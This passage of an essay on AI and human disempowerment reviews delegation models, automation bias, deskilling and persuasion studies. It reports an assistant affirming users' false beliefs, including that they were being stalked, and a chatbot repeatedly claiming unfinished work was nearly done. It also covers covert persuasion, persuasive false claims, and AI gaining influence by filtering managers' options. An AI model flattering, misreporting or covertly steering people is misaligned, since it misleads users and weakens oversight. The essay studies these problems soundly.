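The percentages depend on the cost curve, but the officer studies less as αe rises as long as the curve gets steeper. Holding e fixed is a bigger departure from Aghion and Tirole's model, which lets the agent choose how hard to work. A human agent works harder when the boss interferes less. An AI model presumably doesn't reduce its effort when the officer overrules it, so a fixed e suits it fairly well.

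Overload also shifts real authority to the adviser. If the officer must oversee four such cases at once, she has to divide her effort among them, and E falls from 0.80 to 0.20 in each. Even the mediocre adviser in the first row then has real authority in 32% of cases. Anyone who supervises a team of AI agents is in this position. Urgency has the same effect, because the principal checks more briefly when a delay costs money, and if congruence is high enough she approves the proposal without checking.

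How often people overrule an adviser is an unreliable measure of who has real authority. Aghion and Tirole warn that an agent who expects a proposal to be refused may never make it. A lending model trained on a loan officer's past approvals might similarly learn not to recommend loans she would reject. A low override rate could therefore mean that she has stopped checking the recommendations, or that her earlier decisions still shape which ones she sees.

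### Asking for advice or handing over the decision

If the officer nearly always accepts the adviser's proposal, she might as well let the adviser decide. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows that a principal does better to hand the decision to the adviser than to ask for advice, as long as the conflict of interest between them isn't too large relative to the principal's own uncertainty.

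Suppose the right credit limit for the bakery could be anything from zero to €100,000, with every figure equally likely as far as the officer can tell. A human broker knows the right figure but always wants the limit to be €10,000 higher. If the broker decides, the limit will be €10,000 too high.

If the officer asks for advice instead, she will expect the broker to exaggerate and will discount the figure. The broker will raise it further to allow for that, and soon she can't believe any exact figure. The broker can still credibly tell her whether the right limit is above or below €30,000. She then sets the limit at the middle of that range, either €15,000 or €65,000. A broker who knows that the right limit is exactly €30,000 would like €40,000, which is equally far from both, so the broker gains nothing by lying about whether the right limit is above or below €30,000. But the officer's limit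 is wrong by €14,500 on average, and she would have done better to let the broker decide.

If a broker wanted €30,000 more, none of the broker's advice would be credible. The officer would set €50,000 and be off by €25,000 on average, which is better than overshooting by €30,000 every time.

Dessein also found that keeping a veto typically leaves the principal worse off unless the conflict of interest with the agent is extreme. An agent who fears a veto has a reason to adjust the proposal to avoid one, so the principal loses information. This bears on laws that require a person to approve an AI system's decisions, because it suggests that a human veto can have drawbacks.

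This case for giving up the formal right is weaker when the adviser is an AI. A model with no stake in the credit limit could report the right figure, so the officer would lose nothing by keeping the final say. But she would improve the decision only if she knew something the model didn't.

For yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a mortgage application, keeping the final say may make no difference, even when the adviser is biased. *Accept or Reject* models a decision-maker who must approve or refuse a project. If she has no information of her own, taking advice leads to the same outcome as handing over authority, because the adviser can recommend enough good projects along with the weak ones to make accepting her best choice.

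When there are more than two options, someone has to draw up the list. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues that an AI system can acquire real authority by choosing which options managers see and how to present the trade-offs, even if the managers still formally approve the decision. For example, the officer might carefully study three rescue plans and never learn that there was a fourth.

### Holding back AI to keep people attentive

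Organisations may have their own reasons to resist this drift. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) changes the roles in the Aghion-Tirole model. The AI works for the firm, and the human is an employee with their own preferences, such as a truck driver who would like to go through a friend's town for lunch. The employee's effort matters when the AI fails to find an answer. As the AI improves, this happens less often, so the employee makes less effort.

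The firm can end up worse off with an AI than without one. Let q be the probability that the AI finds the firm's best option, which is worth 1, and let the AI have the final say. With the simple cost curve from the paper's own example, the employee finds an answer with probability 1 − q, and the firm gets α from the employee's choice. Its expected payoff is

q + (1 − q)²α

At α = 0.8, a firm with no AI gets a payoff of 0.80. An AI that finds the best option half the time lowers the payoff to 0.70, because the employee now also finds an answer only half the time. The AI has to find the best option more than 75% of the time before the firm gains from using it.

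Athey and colleagues conclude that a firm may deliberately use a less reliable AI than it could have. In some cases it may even want an "antagonistic" AI, whose choices the employee dislikes so much that they work harder to avoid leaving the decision to it. A manager seems unlikely to ask for an antagonistic AI, but it is more plausible that a firm would accept a less reliable one to keep its staff attentive.

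Either way, firms in the model have a reason to protect human judgement while the gap between humans and AI is small, but that reason disappears as the gap grows. At q = 0.9, the firm gets 0.91 and has little reason to care whether the employee is paying attention.

Workers may also hand over decisions that their institution would rather they made themselves. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task, give it to AI, or give it to AI and check the result. In the paper's illustrative settings, the worker gets 75% of tasks right and the AI 65%. Success is worth 14 units more than failure to the worker, who therefore loses 1.4 units in accuracy by delegating without checking. If delegating saves effort worth 2 units, the worker still gains 0.6 overall. The institution has more at stake and counts only part of the effort saved, so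 it loses 2.0.

This worker has no automation bias and knows exactly how good the AI is. The second step of the argument therefore assumes more than it needs to, because real authority can pass to an adviser that is worse than the person in charge if the adviser saves enough trouble.

The change can also be abrupt. In the model, a worker who is bad at spotting the AI's mistakes does every task personally if the effort is 1.3 units, but hands over every task if it is 1.5. Workers who check well do better, and some become more valuable to the institution than they were before AI. Huang and colleagues therefore expect skill at checking to matter more than skill at doing the work. The model shows that people can stop checking without being careless. Experiments can test whether real people weigh effort against accuracy as neatly as the model assumes.

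### Can one adviser check another?

Weber described how rulers tried to use experts without giving up control to them. They gathered several experts into a council and made them give formal opinions in front of one another, which kept "one expert in check by others". An officer could do something similar by asking a second AI system or a colleague.

Consulting a second adviser is a weaker check if the first can predict what the second will recommend. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) considers a professional adviser whose client may also consult a widely available AI assistant. The adviser can ask the assistant the same question beforehand. Suppose the adviser wants the client to hold 60% of their savings in shares, the assistant suggests 40%, and the client will split the difference to be safe. If the adviser recommends 80%, the client will settle on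 the 60% the adviser wanted.

The adviser has trouble only when unsure whether the client will consult the AI assistant, because a client who doesn't would take the 80% literally. The adviser therefore loses most when clients consult AI some of the time, and nothing when they always or never do. This result assumes that the adviser can perfectly predict both the assistant's answer and how much the client will trust it, which few advisers could do.

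AI can also weaken checks that people already have on one another. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2026) considers company boards, which both advise the chief executive and decide whether to keep them. Asking the board for help suggests that the chief executive couldn't solve the problem alone, which makes dismissal more likely. An AI adviser is private and nearly free, so the chief executive asks the board less, and the board learns less about the business.

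In the model, the owners respond by appointing a friendlier board, so that the chief executive will risk asking for help again. This weakens supervision and makes the chief executive more entrenched. Giving the board AI as well reverses this only if the board gains considerably more from it than the chief executive does. AI can still raise the company's value by making the chief executive more skilled, but the board loses some real authority to the chief executive, even if the AI makes no decisions itself.

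### Influence without formal power

An AI system can also direct an organisation through people who agree with it. *AI as Strategist* (Gans, 2025) adapts a theory in which strategy is the smallest set of choices that guides all the others. A strategist can get people to follow a plan by controlling their decisions or by convincing them. Formal control adds less the more they agree with the strategist.

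Gans concludes that an AI strategist would need the least formal authority in areas with plenty of data, where he presumes its analysis is best. A transparent AI could lead by influence, whereas an opaque one would need formal control for its analysis to affect decisions. He presents the paper as a thought experiment and admits that describing AI as analytical and humans as intuitive is a caricature. If he is right, though, refusing to give AI any formal power protects people least where AI is strongest. People usually recommend transparency as a way to keep control, but it could make it easier for them to give control away.

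People agree more easily where they can see results. *Can AI Do Strategy?*, the introduction to a journal's special issue, predicts that organisations will let AI into strategy where its performance is easiest to measure, rather than where the reasoning is deepest. If so, a bank would be more willing to let AI set its interest rates than choose which towns to serve, even if setting rates were harder.

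Formal authority can also shift from people to AI. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a policy under which an organisation continually adjusts how much authority it delegates to an AI model as it learns how well the model performs. Ferreira and Li also describe a model by Zhong (2025) in which AI is typically best as the final decision-maker, depending on how many errors each party corrects and introduces. Under either approach, the loan officer who could correct five of the AI's errors but introduce fifteen would lose her authority to sign off on loans.

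### Where an AI differs from an employee

Most of this theory was originally about human agents. In *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson argue that economists' models rarely consider agents more intelligent than their principals, and that the models' results can easily fail to hold when the assumptions change.

An AI may have no interests of its own. Aghion and Tirole's agent cares about perks and career prospects, but *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (2026) treats an AI system as carrying out its instructions, with no preferences and no choice about how hard to work. The conflict of interest remains between the client and the human wealth manager. The AI's weakness is that it depends on the information it is given. If the manager leaves out something the client said, the AI can't take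 it into account unless somebody supplies it later.

Such a system's goals can still be a poor match for what a client or a bank wants, because nobody can write all of that down. Firms often use bonuses to align a manager's interests with their own, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that incentive pay does not work on an AI agent. Organisations can instead limit what the agent may see and do. If they give it wider permissions, they have less checking to do, but more can go wrong.

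An AI's lack of interests also removes a reason to give it the formal right to decide. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal sometimes gives this right to the agent to encourage initiative, since agents work harder when nobody can overrule them. An AI needs no such encouragement, so organisations may leave people formally in charge long after those people have stopped deciding much. If an AI did acquire goals that nobody gave it, as in the takeover scenario, their model would fit it better.

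A bank can also test an AI in ways that no employee would tolerate. It can run the model on ten thousand old applications whose outcomes it knows, then change one detail in each and run them all again. From these tests, the bank can learn how far to trust the model, and it may find that its trust is misplaced. But if the results are good, the officer has even less reason to study each case, so testing makes it safer for her to defer to the model without giving her back any real authority. The bank can also easily copy the model, but a council of identical copies would be a poor version of Weber's council, since they would tend to make the same mistakes.

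Replacing an AI is usually easier than replacing a civil service. Weber thought monarchs had some power over their officials because others were always waiting for promotion, and competition between AI companies could give a bank similar power over its supplier. The bank could drop a model that performed badly, but its officer would then be signing whatever the next model recommended.

If the AI only carries out instructions, real authority over the loans may lie with whoever writes those instructions, perhaps the bank's risk department or the company that trained the model. Weber observed that a bureaucracy works for anyone who gains control of it, and that an occupying army only needs to replace the top officials. The second step of the argument is therefore better supported for the person who signs than for people in general, because someone else may still be in control if they can tell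 what their instructions lead to. If they can't, they are in the same position as the loan officer.

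## Do people still judge for themselves when a capable AI is at hand?

In Huang and colleagues' model, a worker knows exactly how often the AI is wrong and stops checking it only when the effort saved is worth more than the accuracy lost. A real loan officer, with forty files to review and an AI recommendation on each, has only a rough impression that the AI is usually right. Experiments suggest that many people in her position accept wrong answers they could have caught, even when it costs them money.

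### Automation bias

Automation bias can lead the officer to approve an application because the model recommended it, even though the payslips in the file are inconsistent. It can also lead her to overlook a forged payslip because the model didn't flag it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence of both mistakes from aviation and monitoring tasks, where the automation involved no AI.

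In a 2010 review of research from aviation, medicine and the military, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that people skip their own checks because their attention is limited. According to the summary in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), this was especially likely when people had a lot else to think about.

Effort also affects whether people correct an AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions from an AI. They corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra work, as Huang and colleagues would predict. People with a favourable view of AI also corrected fewer, which fits their model less well, because liking AI doesn't make its suggestions more accurate.

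Explanations of an AI's advice don't reliably help people judge it. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions in medicine, cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, even when the clinicians saw a visual explanation of the advice.

### Handing over the task or the judgement

People can give a task to a machine and still judge the result. Friends who split a restaurant bill on a phone let the phone do the division, but if it shows €400 each for pizza, they know somebody mistyped. Psychologists call this cognitive offloading. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) contrasts it with "cognitive surrender", in which people adopt the AI's answer as their own without forming a view that could conflict with it.

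They tested this with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. One puzzle of this kind asks how much a saucer costs if a cup and saucer cost €11 together and the cup costs €10 more than the saucer. Many people first think of €1, but then the pair would cost €12, so the correct answer is 50 cents.

In the first of three experiments, 359 people answered seven puzzles. About two-thirds could consult GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on each question. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, with a short explanation either way. The third experiment, with 450 people, tested whether money and feedback would make participants more careful. Some earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right.

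| | Solved without AI | Solved when AI was right | Solved when AI was wrong | Followed a wrong answer after asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 79.8% |
| Third, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 80.0% |
| Third, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 57.7% |

The 80% in the last column overstates how much damage the AI did. Shaw and Nave count every adopted wrong answer as surrender, but these were the wrong answers people are tempted to give on such puzzles. Without AI, people got 54% of the puzzles wrong, and some of those who agreed with the AI would probably have made the same mistake without it. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% without AI to 31.5% when the AI was wrong is a fairer measure. Participants consulted the AI on 53% of the questions where it was wrong. If it made no difference on the rest, it lowered their accuracy by about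 27 percentage points on the questions where they consulted it, which is still a lot for puzzles that anyone can check with a little arithmetic.

Pay and feedback roughly doubled how often people rejected the AI's wrong answers, from 20% to 42%. They still followed most of the wrong answers, even though the feedback showed that the AI often erred. They solved 63% of the puzzles with AI available and 64% without it, so an AI that was wrong half the time gave these motivated people no benefit. The study always combined pay and feedback, so its results can't show which had the larger effect.

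The second experiment, with 485 people, gave some of them a 30-second limit. Without AI, the people with the limit solved 33% of the puzzles. Those who used AI at least twice solved 71% when it was right and 12% when it was wrong.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether the AI had misled them. In the first experiment, people with AI rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for people without it, but their accuracy, averaged over the AI's right and wrong answers, was only about five percentage points higher. Confidence did not fall noticeably among those who happened to get more wrong answers from the AI. Participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its mistakes, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

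AI advice can also make people less willing to admit ignorance, even when they are paid for accuracy, according to an experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026). The researchers chose questions that the AI almost always got wrong, so they couldn't test whether better advice has the same effect. Fluent language may be part of the reason. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people see an understanding mind behind well-formed sentences much as they see faces in clouds.

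### When deferring is the right choice

Shaw and Nave accept that surrender isn't inherently irrational, and their own figures support this more strongly than you might expect. Suppose an AI is right on a share r of the puzzles, and people use it just as they did in the first experiment. They break even with people who have no AI when

71.0r + 31.5(1 − r) = 45.8

which gives r = 0.36. In other words, the participants would have gained from any AI that was right more than about 36% of the time. With one that was right 95% of the time, they would have solved 69% of the puzzles, while someone who copied every answer would have solved 95%. Their costliest mistake would then have been to leave the AI alone on nearly half of the questions.

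Many people make little use of an AI even when they have one. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants used the AI once or never, and they did about as well as people without it. Shaw and Nave also cite a 2015 study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who found that people often stop using an algorithm once they have seen it err, which researchers call algorithm aversion. But a 2019 study by Logg, Minson and Moore found that people often prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's. When the AI is good, people who distrust it do worse than they could, as did the doctors who had GPT-4 at hand and got little out of it.

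The experiments are therefore most worrying for anyone who employs people to catch an AI's errors. Deferring to the model may be the officer's best policy, but the bank relies on the officer's review as a safeguard, and that review may then let most of the model's mistakes through. Professional reviewers may do better than volunteers solving puzzles, though the clinicians in Jabbour's study were also professionals.

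### What people hand over in private life

The puzzles have right answers, but many of the questions people ask an AI about their own lives don't. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude over one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and their two co-authors had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

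They call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could convince this person that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into ranking economic needs above wildlife when that isn't their real view, or write a public comment for them that misstates their position. Deferring to AI or losing a skill doesn't count by itself, so a sailor who has forgotten how to steer by the stars but has GPS is no more disempowered by this definition.

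A transcript seldom shows what the user's values are, so the researchers mostly measured a conversation's potential to distort the user's beliefs, judgements or actions, whether or not it did. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe.

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Severe potential for distorted value judgements or actions was rarer. The rate for moderate and severe cases combined was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and under 1% in those about software development.

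In a typical case of distorted beliefs, the user asked Claude to confirm a belief, Claude did, and the user then built on it. Claude agreed with some people that relatives or intelligence services were stalking them. In other conversations, it called people's partners toxic or narcissistic, or wrote users' romantic messages word for word and told them how many hours to wait before replying.

The team also looked for signs of actual harm and found that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret taking advice may not come back to tell the chatbot. Most of those who adopted false beliefs kept believing them.

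The researchers looked for a trend in over 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Users gave these conversations a thumbs up more often than average. Approval was below average where users showed signs of having acted against their values or accepted a value judgement that wasn't theirs, but it was still above average where they had come to believe something false. A company that trained its models on such ratings alone could therefore reward conversations that mislead people. The researchers also tested a scoring model of the kind developers use in training, and its scores did not strongly encourage or discourage disempowering answers.

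Sharma and colleagues can't explain the rise. New Claude models came out around that time, but users may also have become more willing to confide in an AI, or different people may have started leaving ratings. The figures cover one product and depend on Claude's own classifications. More than 95% of these were within one level of a human's classification, which isn't a strict test on a four-level scale.

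The study is also a poor measure of deference at work. The loan officer could approve every recommendation for a year without believing anything false or acting against her values, in which case the figures would not include her.

### What users say themselves

Many regular users say that AI gives them more control over their lives. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. The researchers, most of them at Google or the research firm Gemic, collected diaries and visited participants at home and at work in the spring of 2025. Participants most often reported a stronger sense that they could shape their own future. A father in Singapore, for example, had learned enough about autism from a chatbot to test whether his son's clinicians knew their job.

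These users kept using AI after it made errors. A business owner the researchers call Rhonda asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors, and it kept telling her that the work was nearly done. It failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it, partly because AI had helped her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult. A medical student said, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place," after receiving investment advice that included a made-up figure.

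These users knew that AI made mistakes and still judged it worth having, which is evidence that people don't rely on it only because they overrate its accuracy. Their attitude also means that occasional failures, even embarrassing ones, may do little to slow the growth of reliance. Some participants worried about their own reliance. One caught himself about to ask a chatbot for a simple sum and feared that he was "getting dumb". His fear would be justified if unused skills fade quickly.

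Beacock and colleagues deliberately recruited people who had made AI part of their daily lives, which left out people who had tried it and given up. They also stress that feeling more capable is different from being more capable, and Shaw and Nave's participants were more confident than their results justified. The largest gains came from people whose lives were least stable, and Sharma and colleagues found more potential for disempowerment in conversations where users seemed vulnerable. The people who get the most out of AI may therefore also be at the greatest risk of disempowerment.

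### Persuasion

An AI can also gain influence by changing people's minds. People then don't have to defer to it, because they act on views they now hold themselves.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared leading AI models with human persuaders in four experiments with nearly 7,000 participants. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them which they were talking to. Compared with a non-political chat, a conversation with an elite debater raised agreement by 8.3 points, and a conversation with an AI raised it by 4.6 points more than that. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours researching them. AI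 also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. When participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, AI increased donations by 21 pence on average, and the canvassers increased them by 7.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could write. Debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held it to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how far people's views moved. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart. This kind of influence doesn't depend on the AI being right, whereas in the first step of the argument people defer to AI because it is usually right.

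Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders.

Covert persuasion is much harder. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it for whatever they liked. For eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an ordinary version, and some of this group had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

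The covert arguments moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. On a fuller scale of three questions, the covert effect was just detectable, at about a tenth of the size of the open one. The 21 points are far more than Hackenburg and colleagues found because they measure how many people changed sides, not the average change in agreement. Average agreement moved by 0.49 on a five-point scale after the open conversation, or about 12 points out of 100, which is very close to what Hackenburg and colleagues found.

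Covert persuasion had a smaller effect than open persuasion partly because of timing, since the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately. Among participants whose chats had offered an opening for the covert message in the last 24 hours, the covert effect was about three times the average, though still less than a third of the open effect. Exposure was also low. Four in ten participants never received the covert message, even after the researchers added features to steer conversations towards the economy. The others received only a passing mention, and the participants with the most openings were no more persuaded than the rest.

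Participants also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to go on using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would struggle to persuade its users both effectively and secretly. A determined company might do better than the researchers, who used only a restrained written instruction and didn't train the model to persuade. But they had also picked an issue on which opinions should be easy to change.

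Voters are partly protected because they seldom bring up politics with AI. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for one week in September 2026, when only about one in 10,000 American conversations with Claude contained a request for a voting recommendation. The loan officer lacks this protection because she asks the model about every application and expects it to give a recommendation.

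## Do human skills fade once AI does the work?

A loan officer who approves whatever the model recommends gets no practice at judging applications. The third step of the argument is that her judgement then fades and her younger colleagues never develop theirs.

### The irony of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in "Ironies of automation" (1983), a paper about the operators of automated industrial plants. Engineers automate the work they know how to automate, and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Failures are rare and unusual, so the operator needs more skill than before to deal with them. But operators used to build and maintain that skill by doing the routine work, which the machine now does.

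Suppose the loan officer used to assess 40 applications a week. If a model handles 98% of them, she gets fewer than one a week, and only those too hard for the model.

Bainbridge also noticed that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had learned the job by hand, and that the next generation of operators wouldn't have that experience. A plant could therefore seem safe for years after automating. She thought the most reliable systems might need the most money spent on training, because their operators would get the least practice.

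### Losing a skill, never learning it, and not trying

Deskilling can mean either losing a skill or never acquiring it. People relearn a lost skill faster than they learned it the first time, but someone who never had the skill must learn it from scratch, perhaps with nobody left to teach them. Medical researchers call the failure to acquire a skill "never-skilling". *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits the term to Berzin and Topol, who also warn of "mis-skilling", in which people learn the AI's mistakes.

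Making less effort is also different from losing a skill. A driver who follows a satnav pays little attention to the route, but may still find the way without it. The experiments on automation bias and cognitive surrender mostly measured what people do with an AI at hand, so they provide little evidence of what those people could do alone. To show that an ability has faded, researchers have to take the AI away, give people a reason to try, and compare them with people who never had the AI, but few studies do all three.

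### Experienced doctors

The best-known evidence that experts lose skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. The centres used the system only on some days, so the researchers could compare how doctors worked without it before and after they had got used to it.

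In the three months before the doctors started using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

A lot else changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long each examination took. The fall was largest at the centres that had started highest, as you would expect if their earlier results had been partly luck.

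Even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found by themselves before they started using it. That difference could be due to chance, but AI usually raises detection in trials, so something other than AI may have lowered the rate. Budzyń and colleagues suggest another explanation, that AI looked good in earlier trials partly because the doctors in those trials had become worse at working without it.

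If AI did cause the fall, reduced effort explains it better than lost skill. To rule out ordinary changes over time, Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months. By the same reasoning, AI is unlikely to have changed those skills much in that time. The researchers also suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when they worked without AI.

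Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested how doctors perform after they stop using AI. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in all, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of patients in whom they found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

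| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers detected no change in either group between the first period and the last. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when their unassisted work was measured, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Any decline may therefore come from a habit that wears off once doctors stop using AI.

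The Norwegian result does not rule out a loss of skill, however. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a true fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a loss, and three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last period.

A longer study also found no decline in detection without AI at any point. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) analysed 4,712 patients from 2021 to 2023 at a single centre that installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve or decline over three years for other reasons, so this result is also hard to interpret.

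So there is little sign that experts quickly lose skills they have held for decades. But colonoscopy is a mild test of the third step, because these doctors still steered the camera and looked at the screen themselves, and the AI only pointed things out. The loan officer in the argument, by contrast, has not assessed an application from scratch for five years.

### People who are still learning

The evidence of harm is stronger for learners. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran a field experiment with nearly a thousand high school students. It consisted of four 90-minute mathematics sessions in about fifty classrooms at a Turkish school in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some students practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, others with a version that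 gave hints but not answers, and the rest without AI.

Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better than those without AI on the practice problems, but 17% worse on a later test that everyone took unaided. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with the hint-giving tutor did 127% better in practice, but only matched the students who had practiced without AI on the test. The tutor's design largely prevented the harm, but the extra success in practice led to no measurable gain in learning, so practice scores alone would have made both chatbots look far more effective than they were.

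Four lessons at one school can't show what happens over years. *PAUSE* (2026) describes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with tutoring software over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent far less time on problems that AI can easily solve, and they did worse on later supervised tests of what they remembered. This was not an experiment, so other changes over the decade may have contributed.

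Adults who already know their trade can also fail to learn something new when they use AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used. Half could ask an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, though Shen and Tamkin report 17. The AI group also didn't finish the tasks significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

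The gap was widest on questions about debugging, or finding out why code fails. Programmers without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned much of what it knew by solving these errors.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal:

| Use of the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
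|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked it repeatedly to fix or check code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

These groups are tiny and participants chose their own approach, so better programmers may have asked better questions. The session lasted about an hour, and participants were told to work as fast as they could on a library they might never need again. Shen and Tamkin expect agents that write code by themselves to harm learning more, because they require even less thought from the user.

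Many programmers say they learn from AI. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri and Houck, 2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft developers about what AI let them do that they couldn't do before. About 37% described work that had previously been beyond them, and some said they had picked up new skills. The survey can't show how well they would do this work alone, and its findings could easily be true alongside findings that people learn less when they use AI. Someone who would never have attempted a task without AI may learn a little from attempting it with AI, while someone who would have struggled through it alone learns less.

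Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, argues that current data can't settle whether AI is eroding skills across a population. AI companies can see which tasks people bring to their systems and what the systems produce, but not whether users are becoming more capable without AI. Experiments measure that directly, though only in small groups and for short periods. Fan proposes linking people's usage records, with their consent, to independent tests of ability, while varying whether the AI gives answers, hints or feedback.

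### Less effort after the AI has gone

Even a few minutes with an AI can affect how people work afterwards. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) asked people to solve fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with the answers, until it disappeared without warning before the last three problems.

In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of those last problems, compared with 74% for people who hadn't, and skipped more of them. But the exclusion rules removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, probably because people with AI could get the answers from it even if they couldn't do fractions. The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone beforehand. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer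 statistically significant.

Participants who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers did worst, solving 65%. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. Again, participants chose for themselves how to use the AI.

Ten minutes is too short a time for people to forget fractions. Those who copied answers had missed the practice that the others got, and some may also have lost patience once they had to work for an answer. They had little reason to persist, since their pay didn't depend on being right. The experiments are good evidence that AI can displace practice, but not that it destroys an existing skill.

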